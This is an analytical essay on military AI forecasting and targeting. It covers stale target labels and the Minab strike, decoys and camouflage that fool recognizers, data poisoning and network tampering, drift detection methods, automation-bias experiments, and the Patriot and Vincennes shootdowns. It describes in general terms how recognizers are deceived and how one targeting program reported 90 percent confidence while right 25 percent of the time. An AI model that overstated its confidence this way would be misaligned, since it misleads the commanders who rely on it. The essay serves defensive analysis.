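An expired label should change to "unknown", and the building should come off the strike list until somebody rechecks it. The forecasting software should stop treating the old label as certain. At the river, the software could keep one set of futures in which soldiers come out of the building beside the southern road and another in which the building is a clinic.

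If thousands of labels expire just as a war begins, commanders will be tempted to override them all, so analysts have to recheck them steadily in peacetime. Rechecking 1,000 buildings every ten weeks, at half an hour each, takes about 50 hours a week, little more than one analyst's job. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, similarly told Reuters that the military should review its target lists periodically and more closely.

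The recheck also has to be independent, because an analyst who sees "naval base" first may look only for signs that fit it. One way is to give an analyst new images and public information without the old label, ask what the building is, and have the software compare the answer with the database. If a note in any connected tool contradicts the label, as the 2019 note did, the software should put the target on hold until someone settles the conflict.

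Commanders will sometimes need to override a hold, for example when enemy soldiers are firing from a building whose record has expired. The system can require the officer to give a name and a reason for each building. That is slower than dismissing a batch of alerts at once, and it leaves a record for investigators.

### The legal duty to verify

The laws of war already require much of this. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but according to Just Security, the rule also binds countries as customary law. Under American doctrine, targeting officers must also use current data and may not simply accept an existing label from a database.

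What counts as feasible depends on the time and resources available. A platoon under fire can do less than a headquarters that has had a fixed site on its list for years. Better software arguably raises the standard, since a commander whose system can compare images of 1,000 buildings in an hour has less reason to skip the comparison.

Failing to verify a target is not automatically a war crime. Just Security judged from the preliminary findings that a mistake based on old data would lack the intent required by the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. It considered a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by acting recklessly, "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The White House and the State Department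 rejected the report. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings, if true, supports the mission's view that commanders knew of a risk, but a general warning about old data is weaker evidence than a warning about this building would be.

Human Rights Watch notes that forces must also cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The UN mission found that the second missile at Minab hit the school's upper floor, where children had moved after the first struck. Just Security says investigators should establish whether anyone checked the result of the first hit before the next missile arrived, or whether the military had programmed all the missiles in advance.

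## When the model no longer fits the battlefield: change, deception and tampering

The brigade's forecast can be badly wrong when its model does not match how the enemy is moving, even with current labels and instant drone reports. Suppose the software's model has the enemy reserve driving up the northern road at 10 m/s, but the reserve is crossing the fields to the east at 5 m/s. The twenty-minute forecast puts the vehicles 12 km to the north, when they will be 6 km to the east. The forecast is off by more than 13 km, and more frequent sightings would not reduce that error.

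### A change in appearance or a change in meaning

Some changes affect what a model's inputs look like. In 2026, Russian forces began painting zebra stripes on military trucks, which Ukrainian drones were hunting up to 200 km behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the recognition software learned from. A person can still easily recognize them as trucks. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's laboratory, explains that such software often relies on very specific features, so it can fail when those are missing.

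Other changes alter what the inputs mean without changing how they look. Russia attacks Ukraine with Geran drones, based on an Iranian design. According to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), Russia now sends cheap look-alikes called Gerberas with them, often as decoys. If a model learned to forecast damage when every drone of this shape carried a warhead, and half the drones in a raid are now unarmed decoys, it will predict about twice as many explosions as there are, even if every track is accurate. Russia also flies the armed drones higher, beyond the reach of small arms, so a forecast based on their earlier, lower flights would overestimate how many ground crews will shoot down.

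*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives civilian examples of both. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may not work in Germany, where the landscape looks different. In 2020, models that had successfully predicted shopping and traffic began to fail because the pandemic had changed people's habits.

Forecasting models are especially vulnerable to changes in what their input data means. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks from past data* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a model that uses past attacks and the weather to forecast which types of drone will attack, where and when. In October, it was ready for the Ukrainian army to connect to its systems. Such a model works only while Russia keeps responding to the weather as it did before. If Russian crews started flying in conditions that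 used to ground them, the forecast would be wrong even if the weather data were accurate.

### Recognizers that were confidently wrong

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, describes a well-known military example of model mismatch in an experimental US Air Force targeting program. The program worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Staff who trusted that figure would have expected 18 of every 20 objects it marked as missiles to be real missiles, when only about five were.

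Maven's accuracy also depended on conditions. Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. A staff that knew only the 60 percent average would have overestimated Maven's accuracy in snow and underestimated it in clear weather.

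Both results are now history, and image recognition has improved since. But reports from Ukraine suggest that hidden and disguised vehicles remain difficult:

- Ukraine's Defense Ministry said in 2025 that its Avengers software could find about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video and detect an object in 2.2 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*
- Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged, according to Air Force Times.
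- An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see in battlefield tests, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

The same article reports that a model from Lancelot Systems, a German company, identifies Russian targets with "over 80% certainty". The company's founder demonstrated this with percentages the model displayed above each vehicle. These appear to be the model's own confidence, as the Air Force program's 90 percent was, so they are not comparable with the 70 percent for Avengers.

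Software can sometimes be more cautious than people. In a test described in Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area*, the Defense Intelligence Agency asked four analysts and a machine-learning system whether a particular ship was in US waters. All five concluded that it was. The agency then removed the ship-tracking feed, which left mainly social media posts and other public reports. The system lowered its confidence more than the analysts did. But software can easily detect a missing feed. When the Air Force changed the camera angle, images kept arriving, and the program had no indication that they were unlike its training data.

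### How often models need retraining in Ukraine

Humphreys told RFE/RL that a recognizer would need thousands of images of striped trucks to learn the new pattern, and that Russia could then change the paint again. A truck with swirls instead of stripes has already appeared.

The clearest public figure for retraining time comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then update the software on all stations remotely. Retraining may be easier for sound than for video, because a new engine makes a distinctive noise that is hard to disguise.

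Collecting the data is only part of the delay. Suppose developers need two days to notice a new paint scheme, a week to collect images and three days to test the retrained model. If the enemy changes its paint every 30 days, the model is out of date for 12 of them, or 40 percent of the time. Halving the collection time would reduce this to about 28 percent.

Ukraine has tried to shorten the cycle by giving developers more data. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's drones and other unmanned systems produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, and the military adds new training data every day. More than 100 companies now train models in the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure government collection of combat data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* says the Dataroom's recordings of aerial targets cover different weather, times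 of day and types of sensor. This variety should help models handle changes in appearance, but the recordings cannot include tactics that Russia has not yet tried.

### When the forecast decides where to look

A forecasting system can also make its own data misleading. If it sends drones to the places where it predicts the enemy will be, it will collect most of its sightings there.

Suppose enemy supply columns use the northern and southern roads equally, and a drone over either road sees one column every ten hours on average. The brigade has 100 drone hours a week. In the first week, the software happens to split those hours 60 to 40 between the roads. It then sends every drone to the road with more sightings.

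| Week | Drone hours, north | Drone hours, south | New sightings, north | New sightings, south | Northern share of all sightings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 87% |

By the third week, the software has 30 accurate sightings but a badly wrong estimate of where the enemy drives. The estimate would have stayed wrong even if the software had kept dividing the hours 60 to 40, because 60 percent of each week's sightings would have come from the north.

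Dividing the sightings by the hours of observation corrects the estimate. The drones saw 26 columns in 260 hours in the north and four in 40 hours in the south, so each road has one column every ten hours. But the southern figure is now two weeks old. If the enemy moved all its traffic to the southern road in the third week, no drone would have seen the change there.

The brigade therefore needs to keep some drones where it does not expect the enemy. If all the traffic were in the south, a column would pass there every five hours on average, and a drone that spent ten hours there would have an 86 percent chance of seeing at least one. Those ten hours would reduce the brigade's coverage of the northern road by a tenth. A commander short of drones will be tempted to cut the southern flights first, especially while the forecast appears accurate.

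### Decoys, false signals and tampering

An opponent can also try to make the picture wrong. The main threats affect different parts of the system, so they need different defenses.

| Threat | What it corrupts | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and disguises | What the sensor observes | A different type of sensor, and a record of how many past sightings proved false |
| False signals | The sensor's reading or a reported position | Comparison with independent sources |
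| Poisoned data | What the model learns | A record of where each training example came from, and tests on trusted data |
| Unauthorized access | Stored tracks, labels or software | Access limits, activity logs and checks that nobody has altered the files |

Deception can be very simple. In 2023, Russia put tires on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models had trouble recognizing a plane with tires on it, according to RFE/RL. CSIS reports that both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery positions, which confuse human operators as well as software. Feints are harder still to detect because the vehicles are real. RAID caught only four of nine, even when it could see every unit.

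Tampering inside the network could be more damaging than a decoy, since one false entry can reach every headquarters that shares the picture. The US Army found weaknesses of this kind in its Next Generation Command and Control prototype in 2025. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote that an adversary was likely enough to gain "persistent undetectable access" that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, describes several faults:

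- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- Outside companies' applications had not gone through Army security assessments. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that the Army still needed to assess.

The missing log affects forecasting as well as secrecy. If someone moved the enemy reserve's marker, staff could not find out who had done it, when the picture had become wrong, or which forecasts had used the false position. The memo described vulnerabilities but did not report that anyone had exploited them. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo also criticized "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

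The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing such flaws, and that the Army had worked with the developer to do so. He said most problems took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. Anduril, the lead contractor, called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

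These flaws were found in an early prototype, and later reports show tighter controls. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes code scans and risk assessments for every application before it enters the system. In one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. But the system has grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, so there is far more to check. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that an Army evaluation of a test early that year left a vulnerability review and trials with degraded communications for later events.

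### Adding up small errors

When a model stops fitting, its errors often become slightly larger or start to lean in one direction. The consistency check on a single track can miss this because each error may be small enough to pass. A running total, which statisticians call CUSUM, adds the errors up:

new total = max(0, old total + e − k)

Here e is the latest forecast error divided by the model's usual error, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total cannot fall below zero. When it passes a threshold h, the software raises an alarm.

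Suppose the software compares the enemy reserve's position with its forecast every ten minutes. If the model fits, the errors average zero. The software subtracts k = 0.5 from each error and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. Seven errors of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 1.6, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.2 then give totals of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.4, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.5. The seventh total exceeds the threshold of h = 4 and raises the alarm, because the reserve is consistently moving farther than the model predicts. Each error on its own would have passed the usual 95 percent check.

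A lower threshold detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms. The table uses a standard approximation for independent errors that follow a bell curve, with one check every ten minutes.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if errors shift by the usual error | Average delay if they shift by half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 hours | 64 minutes | 2.9 hours |
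| 4 | 2.3 days | 84 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 5 | 6.5 days | 104 minutes | 6.3 hours |

At the river, the reserve left the wood at 00:30, and the commander needed a usable plan by 01:40. If the reserve's movements shifted by the usual error from the start, a threshold of 3 would raise the alarm at about 01:34 on average, and a threshold of 4 at about 01:54, which is too late. But the brigade monitors many forecasts. With 50 independent totals and a threshold of 3, it would get a false alarm about every 24 minutes, and officers would soon stop checking the alarms. It might be better to use the low threshold for the few forecasts that affect the next decision and a high one for the rest.

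The method also requires the staff to know what happened. If no drone records where the reserve went, they have no error to add. They also need a reliable figure for the model's usual error, which they may not have. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated.

### Testing for unfamiliar inputs

A conformal test can work before anyone knows the outcome, because it asks only whether an input is unusual. The software gives each image a strangeness score, such as how much it differs from the most similar training image. It then compares the new score with those of earlier images that were not part of the training:

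p = (1 + number of earlier images at least as strange) / (1 + number of earlier images)

If four of 999 earlier images are at least as strange as a new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If conditions have not changed, p will be 0.01 or less for at most 1 percent of images. That still allows up to five false alarms in 500 images, so the software should look for an accumulation of small p values.

One way is to keep a score that starts at 1 and multiply it by 0.5/√p after every image, where p is the image's p-value. The score usually falls after ordinary images and rises after strange ones. Suppose three striped trucks appear in a row, and the software adds each image to the comparison set before testing the next. If their p-values are 0.005, 0.006 and 0.007, the score rises from 1 to about 270. If conditions hadn't changed, the score would have at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, so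 this is strong evidence that something is new. After a long quiet period, the score is close to zero and responds slowly to a change. Engineers can restart it at 1, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm, of up to 1 percent.

The guarantee depends on the images arriving in no particular order from the same mix as before. Thirty consecutive frames of one muddy truck would break that assumption, so the software should count them as one observation. The test also cannot detect a change in what the images mean, so a decoy that looks exactly like an armed drone gets an ordinary strangeness score.

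### Comparing several models

The software can also run several models that were trained on different data or use different methods. Suppose that one night five of them put the chance of a northern attack at 55, 58, 60, 62 and 65 percent, and on another night they put it at 20, 35, 80, 75 and 90 percent. The average is 60 percent both times, but on the second night the models disagree so much that the average is nearly useless, and a display that showed only the average would hide the disagreement.

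Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can share the same error. If all five models learned from exercises in which columns kept to the roads, all five may predict with high confidence that the reserve will take the northern road. Adding a very different model helps more than adding a sixth similar one. A simple calculation of how far the vehicles could travel in any direction, for example, would at least have included the eastern fields as a possibility.

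### Why an opponent weakens the guarantees

These methods limit false alarms under stated assumptions, but they do not guarantee that every change will be detected, and an opponent has good reason to make changes that are hard to detect. Unlike the weather, an enemy commander can also choose when to change, and may save a new tactic for an important battle. A month of accurate forecasts is therefore poor evidence that the forecasts will be accurate on the first night of an offensive.

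An opponent can also change its behavior gradually, so that each week differs only slightly from the last. If the software keeps updating its baseline for normal behavior, it may treat the change as normal and raise no alarm. It should therefore compare new data with a fixed older set as well as the latest one. Regular tests against people who play the enemy and know how the software works would estimate its detection rate better than tests on randomly selected recordings, but the result would apply only to the tactics those people thought of.

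### How retraining can make a model worse

Retraining a model frequently to keep up with change can introduce new errors. Terry Busch, a technical director at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said at a Defense One event in 2020 that the agency had seen a machine "retrain itself to error", according to Nextgov.

This can happen when a model learns from its own outputs. Suppose a recognizer labels 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them incorrectly, and developers train the next version on all 1,000 labels. The new version learns the errors as if they were correct. If the developers then test it against the same labels, each error it repeats will count as a correct answer, and the model will appear to have improved. They need a sample that people have labeled independently, preferably using another sensor.

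Retraining on recent data can also make a model worse at older tasks. Suppose a new version recognizes 85 percent of striped trucks, up from 40, but only 70 percent of plain ones, down from 90. If one truck in five is striped, the model's overall recognition rate falls from 80 percent to 73. Developers who tested it only on striped trucks would miss the decline. Retraining quickly also leaves less time to find poisoned or mislabeled examples in the new data.

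Zvook can update every station remotely, which is a great advantage when an update is right, but a bad update would spread just as fast. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage. Developers can first test the new version on a fixed set that includes old and new conditions. They can then run it beside the current version without showing its results to commanders, give it to one battalion, and extend it to the others only if it works.

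Each stage also takes time, during which most units still use a model that fails on striped trucks. A short trial is reasonable if the old version has become almost useless, but if it still works fairly well, the developers can wait for more evidence. They should decide beforehand which results would make them withdraw the update, because agreeing on this is harder once units have started to depend on the new version.

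Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. The software has to keep that version with its settings and alarm thresholds, since thresholds chosen for one model may be wrong for another. If an update mislabeled 40 civilian trucks as military, restoring the old model will not correct those labels or the forecasts based on them. The software therefore also has to record which model version produced each label, so that it can find the 40 trucks, mark them as unknown and recalculate the forecasts that include them.

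## Why commanders trust wrong outputs, and what reduces it

An alarm reduces harm only if the officer who sees it acts on it. At 01:30, ten minutes before the brigade's deadline, the commander might see a thick arrow pointing to the ford, a 71 percent forecast of a southern attack, and a small amber light that means recent reports fit the forecast badly. The commander may trust the arrow for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

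### Why a wrong forecast is convincing

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as moving guns to a ford because the software wrongly predicts an attack there. An error of omission is missing something the software did not flag, such as vehicles leaving by a road where the display shows no symbol.

A long run of good results encourages both. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If 99 percent of forecasts are right and a staff gets ten a night, it will see a wrong one about once every ten nights, which is too rarely to learn what a wrong forecast looks like.

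Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. The film of fuel trucks should have lowered the probability of a northern attack from 60 to 27 percent and raised that of a southern attack from 30 to 68 percent. A commander who has planned around the first estimates for an hour might move only halfway, to 44 percent for the north and 49 percent for the south. The two attacks would then seem about equally likely, although the southern one is two and a half times as likely.

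An officer also needs enough skill and context to challenge a wrong output. An essay from The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical commander whose AI adviser has trained alongside them for years. The commander gradually gets less practice at reading the ground and the enemy, which the essay calls "cognitive debt", and may panic if the system fails. A young intelligence officer who joined the headquarters a few weeks ago would struggle to win an argument against such an adviser. The essay is opinion, not data, but missing context has already contributed to one shooting, in which the new shift on the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's identification system was faulty.

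Time pressure would be a problem even for an unbiased officer. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that people deliberate less when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them. If the software makes a recommendation every two minutes and a proper check takes five, an officer can check only 12 of the 30 that arrive in an hour.

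A polished display can also keep a commander from noticing that options are missing. War on the Rocks (2026) describes aircraft with minutes of fuel left and an AI that highlights a single building as the target. The commander may weigh that building carefully and still choose badly, because the display never showed the alternatives. The article calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which people give too much weight to an option they can see. At the river, the software pruned withdrawal and removed it from the screen, so even a very skeptical commander would have had nothing to compare with the southern attack.

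### Commanders who thought they could see everything

DARPA studied some of these problems between 2004 and 2007 in its Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control program (MDC2). The Army was considering a force of fast, lightly armored vehicles that would survive by finding the enemy from far away. DARPA wanted to know whether commanders could absorb all the information such a force would collect.

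Soldiers sat in mock-up vehicles full of screens and fought simulated battles against military professionals playing the enemy. Software combined the sensor data into one shared picture. The researchers recorded what was on the battlefield and what the sensors had made available, and judged what the soldiers understood by their conversations and actions. This let the researchers tell a report that never arrived from one that a commander had misread.

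Kott and colleagues report that commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60 percent of the time. The commanders often dismissed or misinterpreted correct reports and overestimated how complete their picture was. Kott and colleagues suspect that the advanced sensors and displays encouraged a feeling of "I can see it all".

The commanders also lost track of which areas their sensors had covered and often missed the gaps, which made an ambush more likely. Some commanders overestimated the enemy and slowed down to collect more information than they needed. Others underestimated the enemy and drove into close contact with too little information.

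More than half of the commanders' decisions were about getting information. Better information did help, since the side with the larger information advantage tended to win. But a commander who misjudges two fifths of the reports already on the screen may gain more from rereading them for ten minutes than from another drone.

Consulting colleagues did not reliably correct a commander's mistakes. Of seven consultations examined in one MDC2 experiment, three improved the commander's awareness, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two reinforced a wrong interpretation. Seven cases are far too few to estimate how often discussion helps, but they show how it can fail, because a colleague who doesn't object to a mistaken interpretation may seem to agree with it. In the later RAID wargames, staffs that conferred more had a less accurate picture of the battle. Harder battles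 may have caused both, so this is weak evidence that conferring did harm.

Because a shared screen showed everyone the same map, commanders assumed that their subordinates understood their intent, but the subordinates did not.

MDC2 is evidence that people overestimate how complete a detailed display is. It is sometimes weaker evidence of automation bias, because much of the information that commanders misjudged was correct.

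### What happens when people get AI advice

The largest experiment on AI advice in a military task used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, and asked each to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

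People changed their first answer 23 percent of the time. Random advice would contradict that answer in about half the rounds, so people probably switched in nearly half the disagreements. Horowitz and Kahn then estimated how often people with different backgrounds in AI would switch after advice from an AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
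| Familiarity (has heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. This is plausible, but the differences are modest, and only 25 of the participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the results at the top of the knowledge scale come from very few people.

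Switching also measures reliance on the adviser, which is not always a mistake. The average participant got 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. About half of the rounds had correct advice, so these figures understate how often people follow wrong advice when they get it. That estimated chance was 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison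 group.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds and concludes that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks too strong, because the cadets' figures seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. The figures cover 516 rounds, close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so they would often have had the right answer before seeing the advice.

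The cadets' lower error rate is more convincing because it remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Military education may explain it, but so could the kind of people who enter West Point, or the fact that the public took the test three years earlier. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

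In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. A battlefield display normally shows its forecast straight away, so people may follow wrong advice more often when using one. Neither experiment could detect errors of omission.

Israeli military personnel were more skeptical of AI than of people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with a realistic replica of an AI targeting aid, with 2,015 participants according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when many civilians might die, and more detailed information closed it.

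Shereshevsky found no automation bias and warned against treating it as an established fact. But the study compared trust in an AI with trust in a human officer, so participants could have trusted the AI less and still trusted it more than it deserved. They also knew that nobody would die. Early reports from Gaza described operators approving suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably wrong, and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders rather than operators made the decision to trust Lavender, and an experiment on individuals would miss it.

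In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets in Australia to watch short films through the sight of a remote gun and decide whether to shoot. Some films had correct AI-style labels on people and objects, some had wrong labels and some had none. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to their decisions.

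In one of the two sets of films, cadets made many more wrong decisions when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle, so a correct label could have helped there. The cadets may have ignored the labels entirely because the organizers had told them the labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Unlike a brigade commander assessing an enemy reserve, these cadets could see for themselves what they were judging.

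Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. Because the survey measured attitudes, it can't establish what the same officers would do during a night operation with a column on the road.

None of these experiments used a current language model that can answer questions and produce arguments for its forecast. Probasco and colleagues worry that natural conversation encourages operators to treat such a system as a human companion and to use it for tasks it hasn't been tested on. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. The paper also examines whether a language model that looks for security flaws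 relies too much on assurances in another program's output. A planning model that reads a forecasting model's output could have the same weakness, with no officer between the two models.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US jet fired on a Patriot radar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

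In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard. That American system was built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit, but the Patriot works in much more crowded skies.

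John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes that early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and that the Army at first told crews not to use it. During the Scud attacks of 1991, crews switched to automatic because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army developed what Hawley considers unwarranted trust in the system. He urged caution in 1992, without success.

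The number of friendly aircraft made this trust especially dangerous. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine missile attacks in the 2003 campaign. If a system had recognized every missile but mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 missile warnings would have been false. In the actual campaign, two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft.

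After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing and officers could take a second look. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18.

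The safeguard depended on an officer remembering, under stress, that an order to get ready was also an order to fire. Displaying "launchers will fire when ready" might have prevented the misunderstanding. The pause also gave officers more time to look at the same false track, but a report from a different sensor would have been much more useful.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that Michael Vane, the general in charge of air defense, worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Breaking Defense quotes Hawley as saying that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

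*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software. It compares the Patriot with the destroyer *John McCain*, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. These explanations are compatible, since poor training left the Patriot crews less able to catch mistakes and the design gave them few chances to intervene.

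Decisions made above the crew also mattered. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, the air defense system on American cruisers and destroyers. It argues that two organizations can use similar technology very differently, and that doctrine, training and certification can make a unit prone to automation bias before its crew operates the system.

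### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favor of their own wrong judgment.

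The Stanley Center gives the opposite account, saying that Aegis misidentified the aircraft and that the crew trusted it too much to object. The Navy's investigation supports Kahn and colleagues on one crucial point. The system's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. The Stanley Center also mentions a complicated user interface, which may help explain how a crew could misread a correct number.

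Advice to trust computers less might have saved the two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003, but it would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the crew needed to look again at what the computer was displaying. If the brigade's officers learn only from the Patriot cases, they may receive a correct warning that the reserve has left the wood and dismiss it because it contradicts what they already believe.

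### When the staff is more stubborn than the software

People held on to outdated beliefs long before they had forecasting software. Kott and colleagues name "belief persistence" as a common cause of the misjudgments in MDC2. The same habit helps explain why RAID's software located the enemy more accurately than the staffs did, although it had none of their experience or intuition. The data therefore contained enough information for a better estimate, but the staffs had not extracted it.

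This is a serious argument against telling commanders to rely on their instincts whenever a forecast surprises them. But it comes from the people who ran RAID, and it is based on games whose possible moves the software's developers knew well. Software can also fail to revise a wrong forecast. Even if it has pruned withdrawal from the possibilities it considers, a sergeant who watches vehicles drive away from the river can still think of it immediately.

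The sensible aim is for commanders to trust the software only as much as its accuracy in current conditions warrants. Suppose the software identifies enemy movements correctly 90 percent of the time in clear weather and 50 percent in fog, an officer manages 70 percent in both, and one night in five is foggy.

| Policy | Share of correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Always trust the officer | 70% |
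| Always trust the software | 82% |
| Trust the software in clear weather and the officer in fog | 86% |

Always trusting the software beats always trusting the officer, so a staff that looked only at the overall average might stop using the officer's judgment and lose the last four points. To use the third policy, the staff needs separate accuracy figures for fog and must know when the sensor is in fog. Maven's past trouble with bad weather suggests that differences this large are realistic.

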